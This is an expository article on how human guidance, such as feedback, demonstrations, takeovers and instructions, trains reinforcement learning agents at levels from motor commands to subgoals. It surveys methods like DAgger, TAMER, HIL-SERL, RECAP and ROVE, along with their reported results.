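# Human guidance of reinforcement learning agents, from single movements to whole plans

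## What does it mean to guide an agent at a higher or lower level?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts toward behaviour that brings more reward. This can be slow. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues noted in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that an agent may need millions of samples of play to get good at one video game. Human guidance is anything a person adds to speed up learning or to replace a reward that nobody knows how to write down. A person can guide the agent's smallest movements, the plan that combines those movements, or something in between.

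### A robot leaves a building

A wheeled robot with one arm is in an office on the fourth floor, and its task is to leave the building. The *state* is everything relevant to its next choice, such as where it stands, which way it faces, and whether the elevator doors are open. A *primitive action* is the smallest choice the robot makes. Here, it sets a speed for each wheel ten times a second. The reward might be one point for going out the front door and nothing before that.

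A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written as a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected total reward, where each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Textbooks call this set-up of states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next a Markov decision process.

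The *horizon* is the number of decisions from the start of a task to its end. If the trip takes five minutes, the robot makes 3,000 wheel decisions. Someone giving directions would count four: go to the elevator, ride down, cross the lobby, and go out through the front door. Both counts are right, so a horizon means little unless we know the level at which decisions are counted.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the second way of counting a precise form. Their *option* is a reusable piece of behaviour, a skill, with three parts:

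- a starting condition I, the set of states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a stopping rule β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

For "go to the elevator", I is the set of all spots on the fourth floor with a clear route to the elevator, π sets the wheel speeds, and β is 1 in front of the elevator doors and 0 along the corridor. The starting condition means that the option's policy needs to cover only the states where the option can run. For example, Sutton and colleagues describe a hand-written routine for docking with a battery charger, which has to work only where the charger is in sight. In the simplest version, the stopping rule depends only on the current state, so the robot could never give up after two minutes in front of a jammed door. They therefore also allow options whose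 choices depend on everything that has happened since the option began, including elapsed time.

A *high-level policy* chooses among options by picking the next subgoal, skill or instruction, and the *motor policy* beneath it outputs the primitive actions. The distinction is not strict, because a primitive action is itself an option that lasts exactly one step, and an option can call other options. Earlier theory treated extended actions as indivisible units, but Sutton and colleagues allowed their internal steps to be inspected and changed. This matters for teaching because a person can then object to either the choice of option or the way the robot carries it out. Treating a sequence of primitive actions as a single choice is called *action abstraction*. Whether it reduces the amount of practice an agent needs is a separate theoretical question.

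At a given spot in the corridor, the robot should turn left if it is heading for the elevator and right if it is heading for the stairs. The correct movement depends on which option is running, so the robot will seem inconsistent to an observer who sees only positions and wheel speeds. A person who corrects the wheels without knowing the robot's current subgoal may well correct the wrong thing.

### The ladder of levels

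A person can guide a robot at several levels. The lowest is the motor command, such as a wheel speed or a small displacement of the arm. The next is the short motion, such as "move arm left" or "turn right". The third is the skill, such as pressing the elevator button, which combines many short motions and has a recognisable end. The fourth is the *subgoal*, an intermediate state or result on the way to the task's goal, such as being on the ground floor. The robot might reach a subgoal by more than one skill. The highest level is the task goal, which in this example is to be outside.

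Robotics researchers now build some of these rungs directly into their systems. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, trained a robot arm to predict a short phrase such as "move arm forward" before each movement, and then to predict the movement with the phrase as an extra input. In their notation, with o for the camera image, g for the written task, z for the phrase and a for the motor action, the policy is a product:

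π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) · π_l(a | o, g, z)

The first factor is the high-level policy, and the second is the motor policy. The motor policy takes the image and the task as input along with the phrase, because "move arm forward" doesn't specify how fast or in exactly which direction. "Pour a cup" and "pick up a coke can" are worded very differently, but the phrases for the two tasks are the same until the robot is holding the object, so data from one task can help with the other.

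Belkhale and colleagues describe a trade-off in how detailed the phrases should be. A finer phrase, such as "move arm forward slowly", gives the motor policy more information but is harder for the high-level policy to predict. A coarser phrase, such as "reach the object", is easier to predict but leaves more for the motor policy to work out. No single level of detail is the natural choice, and the same formula extends to several intermediate levels.

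In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used commands at several levels to guide vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models usually learn from task-level sentences like "put the carrot in the pot". Chen and colleagues used other AI models to relabel an existing collection of robot recordings, expanding 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. The new commands include subtasks ("reach for the carrot"), short motions ("move left") and image coordinates for the gripper to follow or for an object to grasp. Coordinates are somewhat hard to assign to one level because they specify a place, which can belong to a subgoal or to a movement. They help most when the robot can grasp an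 object but does not recognize its name.

### The forms that guidance takes

The level of guidance is what the guidance is about, and its form is how the person expresses it. Five forms cover most of the research. *Evaluative feedback* is a person's judgement of how good the agent's behaviour was. A *preference* is a choice of the better of two behaviours. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, often by *teleoperation*, moving the robot directly with a handheld device or a second set of arms. A *correction* is what a person says or does to change the agent's behaviour during or after an attempt. If the person briefly controls the agent directly, the correction is a *takeover*. An *instruction* states what to do next. Usage varies. For example, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) uses "correction feedback" for when a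 teacher physically moves the robot off its path and the learner assumes the new path is better than the old one.

Each form works at more than one level, as the robot in the office shows.

| Form | At the motor level | At the subgoal level |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | "Bad", as a wheel clips the door frame | "Good", as the robot picks the elevator |
| Preference | Choosing the smoother of two turns | Choosing the elevator route over the loading ramp |
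| Demonstration | Driving the robot down the corridor with a joystick | Walking the route while the robot records only the places reached |
| Correction | Seizing the joystick to steer off the wall | "The elevator, not the stairs" |
| Instruction | "Forward ten centimetres" | "Go to the elevator" |

The standard surveys, the 2019 survey and its longer successor by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, divide the field a little differently. They set aside ordinary step-by-step demonstrations and cover five alternatives: evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals, demonstrations in which the agent sees the states but not the actions, and human attention (where a person looks while doing the task). Their case for the first two is that judging a task is easier than doing it. A coach can improve an athlete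 they could never match, and in one study the surveys describe, agents that learned from human judgements ended up playing an Atari game better than their trainers. Preferences can require even less frequent input. In work by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips one to two seconds long, making as few as one judgement for every 100 actions the agent took.

High-level goals differ from the other items on that list because they name a level, while the others name kinds of signal. The 2021 survey partly acknowledges this by noting that a person could also give yes-or-no feedback on high-level choices, or state preferences over the outcomes of options. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates level from kind of signal. It derives nine dimensions of feedback from 141 papers. One is intent, which separates evaluating,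 instructing and describing from signals a person gives off unintentionally, such as a grimace. Another is temporal granularity, which is whether feedback concerns a single step, a segment, an entire attempt or the agent's behaviour in general.

Even the span of feedback does not quite capture its level. A thumbs-down on the whole five-minute trip has the widest span that a single attempt allows, but it covers the choice of route and all 3,000 wheel decisions at once. The robot may have taken the wrong corridor, or it may have taken the right one and scraped the wall. Working out which earlier choices caused a later result or judgement is called *credit assignment*, and a wide span makes it harder without raising the level of the feedback. Metz and colleagues' framework leaves the size of an action open, so an action may be a joint movement or "move to a location".

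### Words about movements, demonstrations of plans

Much robotics work uses language to guide plans and physical demonstration to guide movements, but this division is not necessary. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 analysis of robotic manipulation, describes systems in which a spoken correction acts directly on the robot's control signals, changing its path as it moves without changing the plan.

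One comment can also guide an agent at two levels. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), an automated judge watches a robot attempt a subtask and writes a comment such as "too high, you missed the sponge". The comment goes both to the component that splits the task into subtasks and to the component that sets the motion's parameters, and either may revise its output. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes how a low-level correction can become higher-level guidance. A person stops the robot and complains that it hit the table while moving. A language model rewrites the complaint as a general rule, to keep a safe height above the table, and the robot can apply the rule to other objects and actions.

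Demonstrations that teach only a plan have a well-known precedent in the study of animals. In *Learning by imitation*, Byrne and Russon (1998) distinguished copying at the action level, which reproduces the details of each movement, from copying at the program level, which reproduces the order of stages and how they fit together while the learner works out the detailed movements itself. Their main example was how mountain gorillas eat stinging nettles. A gorilla strips the leaves off the stem with a cupped hand, twists off the leaf stalks, picks out debris and folds the leaves into a parcel with the worst stings inside. The order of the stages was essentially the same in every animal, but the grips varied. A young gorilla's preferred hand also matched neither its mother's nor the leading male's, the only animals it can watch closely while they feed. Byrne and Russon inferred that the young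 copy the program and work out the grips by practice. They also described the eating of another plant, bedstraw (*Galium*), at several levels of detail, from a paragraph on fingers and grips to "Eat galium".

The gorilla evidence is observational. *Insufficient support for either response "priming" or "program-level imitation"* (1998), a reply published alongside the article, objects that Byrne and Russon had not ruled out trial-and-error learning of the sequence. Byrne and Russon concede that their data do not completely exclude it, though they find it contrived to suppose that the plants would force every animal into the same order while leaving their grips so free to vary. Engineers can use the distinction whoever is right about gorillas. The 2021 survey uses it to introduce methods in which a person supplies the sequence of high-level goals and the agent learns the movements, perhaps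 by reinforcement learning.

### Copying an expert

Two ways of learning from an expert recur at every level. The first, *behaviour cloning*, treats demonstrations as ordinary labelled data. Each recorded state is an input, the expert's action is the right answer, and the learner trains until its answers match. The learner needs no practice in the environment, but its own mistakes carry it into states that the recordings do not contain. Suppose the person with the joystick always kept to the middle of the corridor. If the robot drifts close to a wall, it has no example of how to get away, so it drifts further.

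*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a learner's errors can add up when it imitates an expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T decisions the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For a trip of 3,000 steering decisions and an error rate of one in ten thousand, that is 900. If the same trip is treated as four subgoal choices, even an error rate of one in a hundred gives only 0.16, assuming a motor policy carries out each choice faithfully. These are worst cases, but the paper points to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of decisions.

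Their remedy is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins like behaviour cloning, with a policy trained on the expert's own runs. The learner then acts, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the process repeats. In the corridor, the robot drifts to the wall and the expert labels the states there with the actions that lead back to the middle. With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to roughly uTε. Here ε now measures disagreement with the expert on states the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a corridor u is small, because the expert steers back to the middle within a few steps. At the top of a staircase u may be as large as the cost of the rest of the task,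 and then the guarantee is hardly better than the one for cloning.

### Expert cost and practice

Teaching an agent takes both human effort and practice by the agent in its environment. The human effort spent on labels, checks, demonstrations and corrections is called *expert cost*. An agent that reaches a given performance with little practice has high *sample efficiency*. Behaviour cloning needs no practice but a great many demonstrations. Learning from the reward alone needs no expert once the reward exists, but it may take millions of steps. Most methods of guidance fall between these two and trade human effort for practice. For example, a person who gives only high-level goals doesn't have to teach the movements, but the agent must then discover them by trial and error.

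The number of labels is only a rough measure of the work an expert does, though it can be analysed formally, as Le and colleagues showed for subgoal labels. Metz and colleagues also consider the time, mental effort and expertise that each piece of feedback requires. A preference may replace a hundred separate judgements, but the person has to watch two clips to give it. The easiest kind of guidance to give also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues contrast navigation, where goals are easy to name, with the video game Tetris, where it is easier to show the next move than to state a goal.

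Practice also has drawbacks, which depend mostly on whether the robot is simulated or physical. A simulated robot can hit the wall ten thousand times overnight, but a physical one can break or damage the door. For this reason, according to the 2021 survey, high-level goals alone suit simulated agents, while physical robots often need demonstrations of the movements too. The survey adds that for physical robots, annotating recordings is often cheaper and safer than collecting more demonstrations by teleoperation, so the robot time saved can justify the extra human labeling.

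## How does guidance of individual movements train a motor policy?

The first methods for guiding a motor policy needed only two buttons, one for "good" and one for "bad". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and presses a button whenever they like or dislike what it does. The agent learns a function H(s, a) that predicts the person's judgement of action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up the judgements over time, as it would with ordinary rewards, because a person who says "good" has usually already considered where the action leads. Adding them up could also backfire, because a robot might collect more praise by circling a stretch of corridor where the person keeps pressing "good" than by leaving the building.

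People press the button late, so a wheeled robot that makes ten decisions a second has made several more by the time someone reacts to one. Knox and Stone account for this delay with a probability distribution over reaction times. Each recent action receives a share of the judgement equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, four of the robot's decisions each receive a quarter of the judgement. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Deep TAMER*, assumed a much wider window, from about 0.3 to 4 seconds. With 15 minutes of feedback, they trained an agent that outplayed its trainers at the Atari game Bowling.

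TAMER treats a judgement as depending only on the state and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people do not judge this way. Online participants trained a virtual dog, and they rated the same behaviour more highly when it improved on what the dog had done before. Their method, COACH, therefore interprets a judgement as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

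A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the agent usually does in that state. COACH raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to the person's judgement. Because judgements arrive late, it applies each one to the action taken a fixed time earlier, about 0.2 seconds on a physical robot, and gives actions before that a smaller share the older they are. People tend to praise an agent less once it gets something right, which fits the reading of judgements as advantages, because a routine action has an advantage near zero.

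MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the same robot tended to forget earlier lessons while learning new ones, and it failed at the behaviours the trainer built from simpler ones.

When a teacher only labels a movement "bad", the agent has to work out what it should have done. A robot with a few wheel commands can do this by elimination, but an arm that chooses a six-dimensional displacement at every step cannot. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar developed a separate method, also called COACH, in which the teacher signals "more" or "less" of a movement. A teacher who demonstrates the movement or takes over control supplies the whole action.

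### Why copying errors compound

Ross and colleagues showed that a cloned policy's extra cost can reach T²ε, while DAgger reduces it to about uTε. The gap comes from what happens after the first mistake. Suppose a task has T = 100 decisions, and the policy disagrees with the expert once in a thousand decisions (ε = 0.001) on the states the expert visits. The policy then makes at least one mistake in about one attempt in ten. If the first mistake takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, and every step from then on has a cost of 1, the mistake adds about 50 to the cost, because it comes about halfway through on average. The expected cost over all attempts is therefore about 5, and the T²ε bound is 10. If the robot can instead recover within a single step, it makes 0.1 mistakes per attempt on average, for an expected cost of 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected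 cost when the robot can recover and roughly quadruples it when it can't.

The cloning bound assumes that the learner does as badly as possible in states the demonstrations did not cover. The DAgger bound assumes that the expert will label any state the learner reaches, and that some policy of the learner's type can fit all those labels.

Later theory suggests that the quadratic dependence on the horizon is not inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning that maximises the probability of the expert's actions instead of minimising the number of disagreements. It assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. For a deterministic expert that uses one rule throughout the task, the number of demonstrations needed then does not grow with the horizon, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range. Roughly, a longer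 demonstration contains more labelled steps, and the extra labels make up for the extra chances to go wrong. When up to 1 unit of reward can be lost at every step, the dependence on the horizon is linear, as it is for DAgger. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for labels during practice brings no improvement.

Robot arms may be a harder case because their actions are continuous, so a learner can come close to the expert's action but never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the error of a smooth deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where small disturbances die out by themselves. More complicated policies can avoid this exponential growth, and so can policies learned from demonstrations that cover a wide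 enough range of states.

DAgger is also hard to use when the expert is a person. Someone with a joystick has to indicate the right speed for a robot that is moving under its own control, without feeling the effect of their input. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) lets the person decide when to step in. The person watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and returns control, and the learner adds the person's actions to its training data. But the learner still only copies the person, so it also picks up their slow or clumsy movements.

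### HIL-SERL: takeovers combined with a reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, kept the takeovers but replaced copying with reinforcement learning on the physical robot. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. The operator teleoperates the arm for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that looks at the camera images and gives a reward of 1 when the task is finished and 0 otherwise. It is usually more than 95% accurate.
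2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations and puts them in a demonstration buffer, a store of past experience.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. When the arm gets stuck or heads towards a state it cannot recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, a knob that moves the gripper in any direction.
4. The robot's own movements go into a second buffer, for practice. The operator's movements go into both.
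5. A learning program draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the policy and sends the new version to the robot.

The equal split gives the operator's few movements far more weight than their number would. The learning is *off-policy*, meaning that the agent can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. It trains an estimate of Q to satisfy

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, a′)

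where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q. A takeover therefore serves as evidence about what an action leads to, and if the robot later finds a quicker way, the discount factor γ makes Q favour it.

Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections from the operator worked best, with the robot left to explore in between. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and completing the task, because this inflates the Q estimates and can make training unstable. A hand-designed controller beneath the policy limits how hard the arm can press, so that random movements do not break anything.

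HIL-SERL succeeded in every evaluation trial, with 100 trials for each individual task. The tasks included inserting a memory card, using two robot arms to fit a car dashboard, and flipping an object in a pan. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for each task except threading a timing belt over two pulleys, which took 6. The imitation baseline had an average success rate of 49.7%, and 2% on the timing belt. On most tasks, this baseline was HG-DAgger with as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of human takeovers. HIL-SERL also completed tasks faster, in 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for the baseline.

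Luo and colleagues then removed the takeovers on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Without demonstrations or takeovers, success was 0% on all three. Takeovers seem to matter most where the robot must keep adjusting to contact, and much less for a quick, rehearsed motion.

Live correction was unsuitable for the most extreme of the quick motions, knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because a person cannot usefully take control mid-swing. Luo and colleagues instead supplied 30 demonstrations at the start and let the robot practise alone. It reached a 100% success rate after an hour and a quarter, while a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations reached 8%.

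In the long assemblies, people wrote the plan, and the robot learned only the movements within each part. The designers divided the assembly of a computer motherboard into four subtasks and that of an IKEA shelf into three, trained a separate policy for each subtask, and joined the policies with scripted motions. The system assembled the complete shelf in all ten attempts, compared with one in ten for imitation, but each policy was allowed two tries. Luo and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the method would extend to much longer tasks, and they did not test it in unstructured surroundings.

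### RECAP: practice for a large pretrained policy

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied a similar mixture of demonstrations, takeovers and practice to a large VLA that had already learned many tasks from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. In their method, RECAP, the robot first learns the new task from demonstrations and then attempts it repeatedly, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator ready to take over. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

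A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until success, with failure counting as a very large number. The advantage of a stretch of movement is the number of steps it saved. Suppose the network predicts 200 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 120. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so the advantage is +30.

The standard next step would be to make high-advantage movements more probable, but the VLA generates movements in a way that makes their probabilities hard to compute. RECAP uses *advantage conditioning* instead. The policy trains on all the data, with a text label before each movement that reads "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot works on its own, the program always supplies the positive label, so the policy can learn from failed attempts without imitating them. Movements from takeovers get the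 positive label automatically, which makes sense only if operators correct well.

The VLA also generates the name of its next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it generates any movement. The advantage label comes after that name, so it distinguishes better movements from worse ones but does not indicate whether the subtask was a good choice.

Practice and takeovers more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. Failures fell by about half. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. It practiced assembling boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts on its own and 360 with takeovers. Output dropped after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second.

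The robot also improved without takeovers in two tests. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice raised output by 50%. In the other test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Because both tests excluded takeovers, it is hard to say how much takeovers contributed elsewhere. Amin and colleagues describe them as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They doubt that takeovers can improve finer qualities such as speed, because interrupting a moving robot is disruptive and even experts do it unevenly.

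### HIL-SERL on other people's tasks

Several groups have since run HIL-SERL as a baseline on their own robots, with much more mixed results. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PACT, which keeps HIL-SERL's design but changes how it assigns credit. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) and *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started from policies that could already do part of the task. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a program to do most of the interventions.

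| New method and tasks | HIL-SERL | New method | What the new method adds at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT, five tasks | 58.0% on average | 82.5% on average | A progress model trained on the same 20 demonstrations |
| PACT, hardest task (moving a part between pegs) | 10% | 62.5% | The same |
| Res-HIL, three insertion tasks | 84% to 100% | 96% to 100% | A policy cloned from the same 20 demonstrations |
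| Res-HIL, two cable tasks | 0% | 88% and 100% | The same |
| BEE, hanging a snack packet and placing a bowl | 0% | 85% and 90% | A VLA fine-tuned on 200 to 900 demonstrations per task |
| UniIntervene, five tasks | 81% on average | 88% on average | A recovery program trained on earlier attempts |

Each group was comparing HIL-SERL with its own method, and training was often short. HIL-SERL had 45 minutes for each cable task, whereas Luo and colleagues had given it 6 hours for the timing belt. The BEE comparison is the least even. HIL-SERL had to learn a policy from scratch in a few dozen attempts, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that such a policy needs far more training. The PACT comparison is the fairest of the four, because both methods used the same networks, demonstrations and training procedure, and the gap was still large.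 HIL-SERL's perfect scores probably depended a good deal on ample training time and on tasks cut to a manageable length.

### Which movements does a takeover count against?

Suppose a robot pushes a peg sideways against a board until the operator lifts the peg, lines it up and inserts it. The classifier gives a reward of 1, and the learner passes credit back through the whole attempt, including the sideways push. The discount factor penalises the detour only slightly: at γ = 0.98, the value Liu and colleagues used, ten wasted steps reduce the credit by about 18%. TAMER has a similar credit-assignment problem, because people press the feedback button late.

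To find the mistake, PACT trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate what fraction of the task is complete. If this estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as suspect. It then compares Q for the operator's first action with Q for the action the policy would have taken then. If the policy's action has the higher value, the Q estimates conflict with the operator's choice, and PACT subtracts the difference from the learning targets in the suspect stretch, with the largest deductions closest to the takeover. It also pulls the policy directly towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The share of time under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63.

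Liu and colleagues also compared estimated values in the suspect stretches with the rewards that followed. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five tasks, while PACT's were too low on all five and further off than HIL-SERL's on four. PACT's errors are less serious than they seem, because the operator's rescue had earned those rewards. Still, PACT's correction is best understood as moving the estimates in the right direction, and Liu and colleagues do not present it as an exact value for each movement.

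Res-HIL uses a much simpler rule. It penalizes the last three actions before a takeover, deducting 0.05 from the reward of the most recent, 0.03 from the second most recent and 0.018 from the third. A success earns 10. At seven actions a second, the penalty reaches back less than half a second, close to the delays in TAMER and COACH. On an easy peg-insertion task, Res-HIL reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help.

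By taking over, a person can also show *how* they want the task done, which a reward for finishing it does not capture. One insertion task in Iavorskaia and colleagues' study required fitting a lid into an opening one edge at a time. HIL-SERL learned to push some lids straight through, which could damage the parts. Its successful attempts took 2 seconds, compared with 6 for Res-HIL, and it would have scored 100% instead of 84% if pushing lids straight through had counted as success.

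*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a robot that had to press a bell from above but tended to approach from the side. The method treats each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the one the robot was about to take. A learned gate sets how strongly that preference influences the policy in each state. The gate's value is larger where the operator's action has a higher Q-value than the policy's current choice, and it falls as the policy catches up. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes the gate towards zero to keep the operator's preferences from influencing the policy there.

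### Starting from a policy that half works

Res-HIL and BEE leave an existing policy frozen and learn only an adjustment to it:

a = a_base + a_res

The first term is the frozen policy's action, and the second is the residual, which the robot learns through practice. In Res-HIL the residual starts at zero, so the robot begins with the skill it learned from demonstrations. When the operator takes over, the residual is trained directly to match the difference between the operator's action and a_base. Without this copying, success on the easy peg task reached only 20% in 30 minutes.

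Res-HIL's lead over HIL-SERL was largest on the cable tasks, in which the robot had to route a cable around a post and then plug it in. Takeovers and practice raised Res-HIL's success from 46% to 88% with two cameras, and from 70% to 100% with a third camera that showed the post. A policy cloned from 100 demonstrations, which took about an hour to record, did nearly as well, reaching 80% with two cameras and 92% with three. Res-HIL's 20 demonstrations, at the same rate, and 45 minutes of supervised practice also add up to about an hour, but the operator spent much of that time watching rather than steering. With three cameras, Res-HIL matched the 100-demonstration policy after ten minutes of practice.

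BEE rests on an observation about the corrections themselves. Zhao and colleagues recorded takeovers while a robot plugged in a phone charger and found that operators adjusted some joints of the arm much more consistently than others. The spread of corrections differed about threefold between the most and least consistent joints. BEE therefore trains a model to predict both the operator's correction and its spread for each part of the action. The penalty for departing from the prediction is

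ρ = (1/D) Σ (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i²

where a_i is one component of the policy's action, â_i is the predicted human action, σ_i is the predicted spread and D is the number of components. Where operators agree, σ_i is small and the policy must stay close to them. Where they vary, the reward has more say. Replacing the separate spreads with a single limit for the whole action made little difference on the charger, where the robot was already nearly perfect, but success at hanging the snack packet fell sharply.

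### When the takeover itself is poor

RECAP's automatic positive label and HG-DAgger's copying both assume that operators know what they are doing. This is reasonable for an arm with a simple gripper and a 3D mouse, but less so for a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands. *ROVE* (2026) describes operators taking over such a robot with a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset. The operator first has to match the robot's posture, usually when the robot is already close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back or take time to get used to the robot's position before making progress. Spoken corrections would avoid this, but they would give a vaguer signal.

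The researchers tested several methods on two tasks, wiping marks off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. On both tasks, HG-DAgger did worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often moved hesitantly, as its teachers had. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect on the phone charger task, where DAgger reduced success from 90% to 63%. Adding corrections can therefore make a policy worse if the policy copies all of them.

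ROVE separates the operator's awkward start from the useful recovery that follows and applies a penalty at the boundary between them. It then trains a value function, giving errors more weight when an outcome is better than predicted than when it is worse, so the prediction settles near what a good recovery achieves instead of the average of good and bad ones. The policy learns from the resulting advantages, much as in RECAP, but ROVE does not automatically treat takeovers as good. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster.

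Where the boundary is placed seems to matter. In a version of ROVE that estimated value over longer stretches, moving the penalty to the moment of takeover lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50%, though with 20 trials per policy, that is a difference of three trials.

### Takeovers without a person

Every method so far needs someone to watch the robot and step in. UniIntervene automates much of this. The program predicts the outcome of the robot's current action and estimates its value. It then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, because a single low estimate may only reflect the brief dip that often occurs when a part touches its socket. It gives the total less weight when the task is nearly complete. If the robot has stalled for long enough, the program searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar situation, retrieves a good state that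 the robot later reached in that attempt, and steers the robot towards it.

Adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced the share of time under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% across five tasks, while average success rose from 81% to 88%. With 20 trials per task, the improvement in success is modest, but the reduction in human effort is large. An alternative that predicts failures and learns to recover from them reduced human control to 24.6%, but its success rate was 77%, slightly lower than that of HIL-SERL alone. Deng and colleagues still relied on people. The memory holds recoveries from past takeovers, the value estimates come from earlier successes and failures, and an operator still has to step in when the program's own recovery is not enough.

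## When do longer action steps reduce the practice an agent needs?

An agent that learns from reward alone must first reach the reward by chance, and every extra decision makes this less likely. Suppose a task has a single correct path of 20 moves, with four choices at each move and a reward only at the end. An agent that moves at random finds the path with probability (1/4)^20, or about once in 10^12 attempts. At one attempt per second, that would take about 35,000 years. Now suppose the agent chooses among four skills that each carry out five moves, and one sequence of four skills completes the task. Choosing at random, it finds that sequence with probability (1/4)^4, or about once in 256 attempts, which would take about four minutes at the same rate.

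This assumes that the skills already work. If each skill reaches its subgoal only half the time, the chance of success falls by a factor of 16, to one in 4,096. An agent that has to learn the skills too can still save a lot of practice if it gets a reward at each subgoal. There are only 4^5 = 1,024 sequences of five moves, so finding all four skills by chance takes about 4,000 short attempts. Without these rewards, a random search over single moves is as unlikely to succeed as before. Most real tasks are more forgiving than this one, because many paths lead to the goal and the agent can undo some of its mistakes.

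### How quickly a reward travels back

After its first success, the agent still has to learn which early choices helped. In Q-learning, a standard method, it updates its estimate of Q after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Each estimate depends on the one for the next state, so news of a reward travels back one move at a time. For options, Sutton and colleagues describe a version that makes one update when the option ends:

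Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Now s′ is the state where option o stopped, k is the number of moves it took, and r is the total reward along the way, with each part discounted for its delay. The factor γ^k discounts a long option as much as the k moves inside it.

On the same 20-move path, with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end, the first success changes only the value of the last move. The second success changes the value of the move before it, and the first move gets its correct value, 0.9^19 or about 0.135, after 20 successes. With options of five moves each, the first choice gets the same value after four successes.

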